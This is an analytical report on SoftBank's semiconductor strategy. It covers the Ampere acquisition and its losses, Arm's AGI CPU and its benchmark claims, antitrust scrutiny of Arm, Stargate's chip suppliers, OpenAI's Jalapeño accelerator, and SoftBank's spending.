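Ampere's engineers are the better argument for the price. In its notice, SoftBank stressed that Ampere had roughly 1,000 of them, and that their experience of "developing and taping out" Arm-based chips would complement Arm's design skills. Arm had always left that work to its customers, but Ampere's staff had done it several times for data-centre chips and had also designed their own cores. According to Sisco, Son has also said that Arm, Graphcore and Ampere together would give SoftBank key technologies for making AI chips.

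At $6.5 million per engineer, this was still a very expensive way to recruit. The purchase price would have covered Ampere's 2024 operating loss for more than twelve years. SoftBank could have hired a large team for much less, but it would have needed years to find the people and get them ready to produce a server chip together. The price makes sense only if Son puts a very high value on saving that time. Raine Securities gave SoftBank an opinion that the price was fair, but it is part of the same firm that advised SoftBank on the deal, so its opinion adds little independent support.

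Ampere may also struggle to find buyers for its chips. The largest cloud companies use Arm-based CPUs that they design themselves, such as Amazon's Graviton, Google's Axion and Microsoft's Cobalt. SoftBank Group's *2027年3月期 第1四半期 決算説明会* (2026), the record of an August 2026 results presentation, puts Arm's share of the CPUs going to the leading cloud companies at roughly half. Arm earns royalties from these chips, but each one takes a potential sale from Ampere. Ampere's best prospects are therefore cloud companies that want Arm-based servers but are too small to design their own processor.

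The main exception was Oracle, which was Ampere's largest customer and used the chips in its cloud business, according to heise's *ARM server CPUs*. But Oracle also owned nearly a third of Ampere and stood to gain from its success, so its orders were weaker evidence of demand than an unconnected buyer's. The sale to SoftBank removed that incentive. By August 2026 Oracle had signed up as a launch partner for the Arm AGI CPU, which competes for similar buyers. Oracle can use both chips, but Ampere now has to compete with another SoftBank company for its most important customer.

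### Ampere's first year under SoftBank

Ampere continued to lose money after the sale. SoftBank Group reports that Ampere had sales of ¥2.2 billion (about $14 million) and a net loss of ¥35.3 billion (about $221 million) between 25 November 2025 and 31 March 2026. At that rate, a full year would bring sales of about $39 million and a loss of more than $600 million. Those annual sales would be more than twice the 2024 figure but below the 2023 figure. They may overstate the recovery, because SoftBank's figure includes any chips or services that Ampere sold to other SoftBank companies.

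Ampere may have lost money faster after the purchase than before it. SoftBank calculated what the group would have earned if it had owned Ampere from April 2025. The difference from its actual results implies that Ampere lost about ¥26 billion in the eight months before the sale, compared with ¥35.3 billion in the four months after it. The calculation is unaudited and may include other adjustments. Staff pay could explain part of the increase. SoftBank Group's *Q1 FY2026 Earnings Results* (2026) attributes a ¥200.5 billion rise in the chip businesses' overheads for April to June 2026 mainly to share awards for Arm's growing workforce and share awards resulting from the Ampere purchase.

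SoftBank now reports Ampere, Arm and Graphcore together in a division called AI Computing. The division had sales of ¥640.3 billion in the year to March 2026 and lost ¥137.3 billion before tax, compared with a loss of ¥10.9 billion the year before. Ampere contributed about 0.3% of the sales but a much larger share of the loss, although SoftBank owned it for only four months of that year.

James was still chief executive when the sale closed. The 2026 financial report names Jeff Wittich, the chief product officer, as Ampere's representative, which suggests that James has since stepped down. At the August 2026 results presentation, SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, spoke at length about demand for Arm-based server CPUs and about the Arm AGI CPU, but did not mention Ampere.

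SoftBank's accounts also record ¥1,078.6 billion of goodwill for Ampere, or about $6.9 billion. Goodwill is the part of a purchase price that a buyer cannot assign to specific assets, such as cash, buildings or patents. Here it is larger than the price because Ampere's recorded liabilities exceeded its recorded assets. The figure was provisional because SoftBank had not finished valuing what it had bought, and it could revise the amounts for a year after the purchase. Some of the goodwill may therefore be reassigned to chip designs and other technology. The rest depends on Ampere's future profits, and SoftBank will have to write it down if it stops expecting them.

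## How do the chip companies fit with Arm and Stargate?

Arm is at the centre of SoftBank's chip business, and in 2026 it began selling chips as well as licensing designs. On 24 March it announced the Arm AGI CPU, its first finished data-centre processor, which competes with Ampere's chips and those of some Arm licensees. OpenAI and Oracle have mostly chosen other companies' hardware for Stargate, even though the project looks like an obvious buyer for everything the group makes.

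### Arm's first chip

The AGI CPU has up to 136 cores and a power rating of 300 watts, or about 2.2 watts per core, according to Arm's launch announcement (2026). The cores are Neoverse V3, one of Arm's designs for servers, and TSMC manufactures the chip. Rißka explains in *Arm AGI mit Neoverse V3* that each processor has two pieces of silicon with 70 cores each. Arm uses only 68 cores on each piece, so it can still sell pieces with one or two faulty cores.

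Like Ampere's processors, the chip runs one stream of instructions per core. Its memory is faster, with twelve channels of DDR5-8800:

**12 channels × 8 bytes × 8.8 billion transfers a second ≈ 845 GB/s**

That is about two and a half times the bandwidth of an eight-channel AmpereOne, but only about a tenth that of Nvidia's B200. To run a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, the AGI CPU would have to read all of them for each token, so it could generate at most 12 tokens a second for one user. Arm therefore sells it for supporting work, such as managing accelerators and running the ordinary software that AI agents use. Arm estimates that data centres will need more than four times as much CPU capacity per gigawatt as they have now.

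Meta helped to develop the chip and is its lead customer. At the launch Arm also named OpenAI, Cerebras, Cloudflare, F5, Positron, Rebellions, SAP and SK Telecom as customers. By September Arm's list of supporters included Oracle and the cloud company Verda (Patrizio, 2026, *Arm expands AI chip push with Neoverse CSS N4 and AGI CPU*). Cerebras, Positron and Rebellions make AI accelerators, as does Graphcore, but Arm did not name Graphcore as a customer. Neither Graphcore nor Ampere was among the more than 50 companies that Arm listed as supporting the launch.

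Arm expects the chip to bring in up to $2 billion over the two financial years to March 2028. It has orders from several customers that run into 2027, and the first commercial deliveries are due between January and March 2027, according to 凤凰网科技's *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润降45%* (2026). In July, *Arm readies AGI CPU shipments, eyes 3Q stream in fiscal 2028* (Wang, 2026) reported that Arm was preparing to ship by the end of 2026, so the schedule may have slipped by a few months.

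Nearly all of the $2 billion would therefore have to come in five quarters, at about $400 million each. That would add more than 25% to Arm's present sales, though at a much lower margin than licences and royalties. Haas said in November that he had become more confident of the target, and Arm attributed this to new supply and a better mix of customers. Goldman Sachs nevertheless kept its "sell" rating on the shares, according to 羅 (2026), in *〈財報〉Arm營收年增27%仍難振信心 權利金收入失色、盤後一度跌3.5%*. The bank expected investors to watch whether Arm could obtain enough chips.

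The longer-term forecast is more speculative. Futurum's *Arm’s $15 Billion CPU Opportunity Hinges on Agentic Data Center Design* argues that Arm is betting that CPUs, not accelerators, will become the main limit on AI data centres. That would be a change from today, when companies build them around GPUs.

### An older core and late benchmarks

Arm presented the chip's design at the Hot Chips engineering conference in August 2026 but gave no benchmarks of its own. Rißka criticised this and was surprised by the compromises in the design. Its Neoverse V3 core, which Arm had unveiled two and a half years earlier, lacks SME2, a newer set of instructions for matrix arithmetic that some phone chips already have. He doubted the processor would be a great success and expected the large cloud companies' own Arm-based chips to keep gaining ground.

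The missing instructions matter less if an accelerator does the matrix arithmetic. The AGI CPU also has 96 fast PCIe connections for accelerators and other devices, compared with 16 on Nvidia's Vera CPU, so it is easier to combine with hardware from different suppliers. The older core is a bigger problem in the ordinary server work Arm is selling the chip for, because buyers can compare it directly with new processors from AMD and Nvidia.

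*Arm says its AGI CPU delivers nearly 2X the performance per rack* (Uko, 2026) reports on benchmarks that appeared in October. Arm claimed an average lead of 20% per chip over AMD's EPYC 9755 in seven tests, and nearly twice the performance from a full rack of servers. Arm developed the method with Fujitsu, Meta and OpenAI, two of which are customers for the chip. Signal65, an analysis firm, supported the results but ran no hardware tests, according to *Az Arm bemutatta új AGI CPU-ját* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026). That article also gives several individual scores. Arm's chip was 97% faster at fastText, a program for classifying text, and 13% faster at SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. It was 12% slower with the MySQL database and 5% slower with Milvus, a database often used to find documents for AI models.

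The average therefore depends heavily on one very good result. The rack figure also depends on electricity. In Arm's model, a rack with 24 kilowatts of power holds 21 to 23 Arm servers but only 13 AMD servers, so with 22 Arm servers:

**22 ÷ 13 × 1.2 ≈ 2.0**

陶 (2026), in *智能体AI重写CPU考卷*, gives the exact average as 1.99x, just below the "more than 2x" that Arm estimated in March. Most of the lead comes from fitting more servers into the same power limit, which is a real advantage where electricity is scarce but a smaller one where a data centre has power to spare. The EPYC 9755 also dates from 2024, so it will be more than two years old when Arm's first customers receive their chips. AMD relies on modelling too. Its *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* (2026) assumes a 100-kilowatt rack and claims "clear rack-scale leadership" for AMD's processors. Until Arm's customers publish their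 own results, the evidence supports the claim that Arm's CPU is competitive, but not that it is twice as good as AMD's.

### Competing with its own customers

Arm's licensing business depends on companies that now have reason to see it as a competitor. Arm says its technology was in more than half of the server CPUs going to the largest cloud companies in 2025, up from 15% in 2024. It expects that share to exceed 60% by the end of 2026, based on chips that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia design themselves. Each has to show Arm some of its plans to license the right technology, and each would suffer if Arm kept its best designs for its own products.

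Qualcomm, which makes phone and computer chips, has objected most openly. In 2024 it complained to the European Commission that Arm was restricting access to licences and withholding important technology, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Arm Holdings to face US antitrust probe over chip tech* (2026). South Korean officials inspected Arm's Seoul offices in 2025.

In May 2026, six months after the FTC allowed SoftBank to buy Ampere, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the agency was investigating Arm too. It was examining whether Arm would refuse licences for CPU designs or lower their quality, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arm Is Said to Face US Antitrust Probe Over Chip Technology* (2026). The investigation does not show that Arm has done either.

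Arm called Qualcomm's allegation "baseless" and, in a statement carried in a Reuters report by Babu, accused Qualcomm of seeking an advantage in a commercial dispute between the two companies. That may be true, since Qualcomm made its complaint well before Arm announced the AGI CPU. Whatever Qualcomm's motives, it is still an open question whether a supplier of designs can treat its competitors fairly. Arm's more general answer is that customers now have more choice, since they can license a core, license a larger block of ready-made design, or buy a finished chip.

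Other large licensees have been friendlier in public. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all gave supportive quotes for Arm's launch, though Amazon, Google and Microsoft also used theirs to promote their own processors. These companies seem content for Arm to sell chips to others while they keep designing their own.

Ampere is less protected because it competes with Arm's AGI CPU for the same customers and depends on Arm for its instruction set.

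### Haas's second job

On 21 April 2026 SoftBank made Rene Haas chief executive of SoftBank Group International, and he continued to run Arm. SoftBank Group describes SoftBank Group International as an "operating platform" that oversees some of its foreign subsidiaries, and says Haas is meant to make its chip and AI companies more efficient by coordinating them. SoftBank's notice does not mention Izanagi or a merger.

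A few days earlier, the Financial Times had linked the appointment to Izanagi, citing unnamed sources. According to a Reuters summary in the Deccan Herald, the sources expected Haas to become one of the most senior people working with Son, but not to run the Vision Fund or SoftBank's energy business. SoftBank has confirmed the appointment but not the link to Izanagi.

Haas can now encourage Arm, Ampere and Graphcore to share engineers or plan products together. By December 2026, there was no public sign that SoftBank had merged them or assigned them a joint chip. Merging Arm and Ampere would end the competition between their CPUs, but it could make Arm's other licensees more suspicious while the FTC is investigating.

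Haas has a conflict of interest too, because he now has to serve both SoftBank and Arm's outside shareholders. Those shareholders own a little over a tenth of Arm and gain nothing if it helps Graphcore or Ampere on generous terms. Arm's launch announcement included a standard warning to investors that SoftBank's interests might conflict with theirs.

### Who chooses Stargate's chips?

When SoftBank agreed to buy Ampere, Data Center Frontier's *With Ampere Deal, SoftBank Tightens Its Grip on AI Data Centers* argued that the group was building "leverage" over AI data centres. The Next Platform (2025) pointed out that SoftBank already owned Arm, which could make a CPU for OpenAI's systems, and Graphcore, which made accelerators. The idea is attractive because Stargate could cost up to $500 billion. If SoftBank pays for the buildings and owns companies that make the chips, it might seem able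 to guarantee those companies a buyer.

SoftBank pays for only part of Stargate. At the launch in January 2025 the partners gave SoftBank "financial responsibility" and OpenAI "operational responsibility". The Next Platform expected most of the money to come from MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. By July 2025 OpenAI was using the name Stargate for its whole data-centre programme, including separate partnerships with Oracle, SoftBank and the cloud company CoreWeave. That month OpenAI and Oracle announced another 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, which SoftBank was not helping to finance, according to OODA Loop's *Oracle to Supply OpenAI With 2 Million AI Chips for Data Centers*. In September 2025, when the partners announced five more sites, SoftBank described its contribution as data-centre design and expertise in energy. Son mentioned Arm as a partner, but not Graphcore or Ampere.

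SoftBank also did not choose the computers at Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI told Bloomberg that Oracle was responsible for buying and operating the supercomputer there, according to Data Center Dynamics. Oracle planned to spend about $40 billion on roughly 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for Abilene, according to a Financial Times report summarised by SiliconANGLE (2025). Bloomberg reported that 64,000 were due to be installed by the end of 2026, which may be only part of the purchase.

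SoftBank earns some money, through Arm, from the Nvidia chips used in Stargate. Each GB200 contains two GPUs and a 72-core CPU called Grace, which uses Arm's technology, so Nvidia pays Arm for it. Graphcore doesn't benefit from these sales, because every Nvidia GPU in a Stargate data centre does work that a Graphcore accelerator might have done.

OpenAI has also looked for alternatives to Nvidia, but not at Graphcore. In 2025 it agreed to buy six gigawatts of AMD's accelerators, in a deal that could give it up to 10% of AMD's shares. It also planned ten gigawatts of custom chips with Broadcom. SoftBank held about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025, which gives it influence but not control. OpenAI also has a financial reason to choose AMD's chips over SoftBank's, because it could own part of AMD.

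The AGI CPU is the exception because OpenAI is a named customer, so some of these chips may well end up in Stargate data centres. Arm has not said how many OpenAI will buy or where it will install them. By December 2026 there was no public sign of a Stargate order for a Graphcore accelerator or an Ampere CPU. SoftBank may find it easier to introduce its chips at sites it develops itself, but OpenAI would still have to want to run its models on them.

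### OpenAI's own accelerator

OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled OpenAI's accelerator, Jalapeño, on 24 June 2026 (Shilov, 2026, *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*). Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* lists 216 GB of high-bandwidth memory, up to 15.4 TB/s of bandwidth and a 700-watt power rating. One chip could therefore hold the 70-billion-weight model that needs about 78 of Graphcore's Bow chips. It could generate at most 220 tokens a second for one user, compared with 114 on Nvidia's B200. The 78 Bow chips together would still have a much higher limit.

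OpenAI's Jalapeño chip has less arithmetic power than Nvidia's best GPUs, but OpenAI claims that it answers faster than Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems and does more work per watt. Samples were running in OpenAI's laboratories by August, and the company plans groups of up to 2,048 chips.

This is bad news for SoftBank. It would have to persuade OpenAI to use an Izanagi accelerator in place of, or alongside, a chip that OpenAI designed around its own models and that reached tape-out in only nine months. Graphcore has not announced a new chip in more than two years under SoftBank.

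Arm had a better chance of supplying the CPU. The Information reported in 2025 that Arm was designing one to accompany OpenAI's Broadcom chip, and that OpenAI might also use it with Nvidia and AMD systems. Unnamed sources said the work could be worth billions of dollars, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI chose AMD's Turin CPUs for its first Jalapeño systems, but it could still use Arm's CPU in later ones.

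### What SoftBank has spent

The known spending on Graphcore and Ampere comes to about $7.5 billion. Other sums in the story are much larger:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ampere purchase | $6.5 billion |
| Graphcore purchase, as reported | $0.5–0.6 billion |
| Graphcore's April 2026 funding | $0.457 billion |
| **Total for the two companies** | **about $7.5 billion** |
| SoftBank's share of the reported Izanagi scenario | $30 billion |
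| SoftBank's agreed investment in OpenAI | $30 billion |
| Oracle's reported Nvidia order for Abilene | about $40 billion |
| Maximum reported for Izanagi | $100 billion |
| Nvidia's revenue in one quarter | $115.8 billion |

The figure for Nvidia's revenue comes from Xinhua's report of November 2026. At that rate Nvidia takes in $7.5 billion in about six days. Revenue and investment are different things, and SoftBank's total leaves out Graphcore's smaller share issues, Ampere's losses and Arm's own research. Arm alone spent $857 million on research and development between July and September 2026, including share awards to staff, which is more than SoftBank reportedly paid for Graphcore. Even so, SoftBank's spending on buying and funding the two companies is only about a quarter of its own supposed share of the Izanagi money.

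SoftBank has paid for its AI investments partly by selling assets, including its Nvidia shares, and partly by borrowing. Tom's Hardware reports that it has "borrowed heavily" against its Arm shares. The lender takes shares as security, so SoftBank can raise cash without giving up control of Arm. If the share price falls far enough, the lender can usually demand more security or early repayment.

Arm's share price therefore matters to the whole group. SoftBank's stake in Arm was worth a little under $200 billion in May 2026, when the shares traded at about $208. The stake would be worth about $150 billion at Goldman Sachs's target of $160, which would leave SoftBank with much less to borrow against.

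SoftBank's chip businesses also compete with OpenAI for this money. The $30 billion investment is four times what SoftBank has spent buying and funding Ampere and Graphcore, and SoftBank has pledged tens of billions more for OpenAI's data centres. Some of that spending helps Arm, because AI data centres need CPUs. Much of the rest pays for accelerators from Nvidia and other companies that Izanagi would have to beat.
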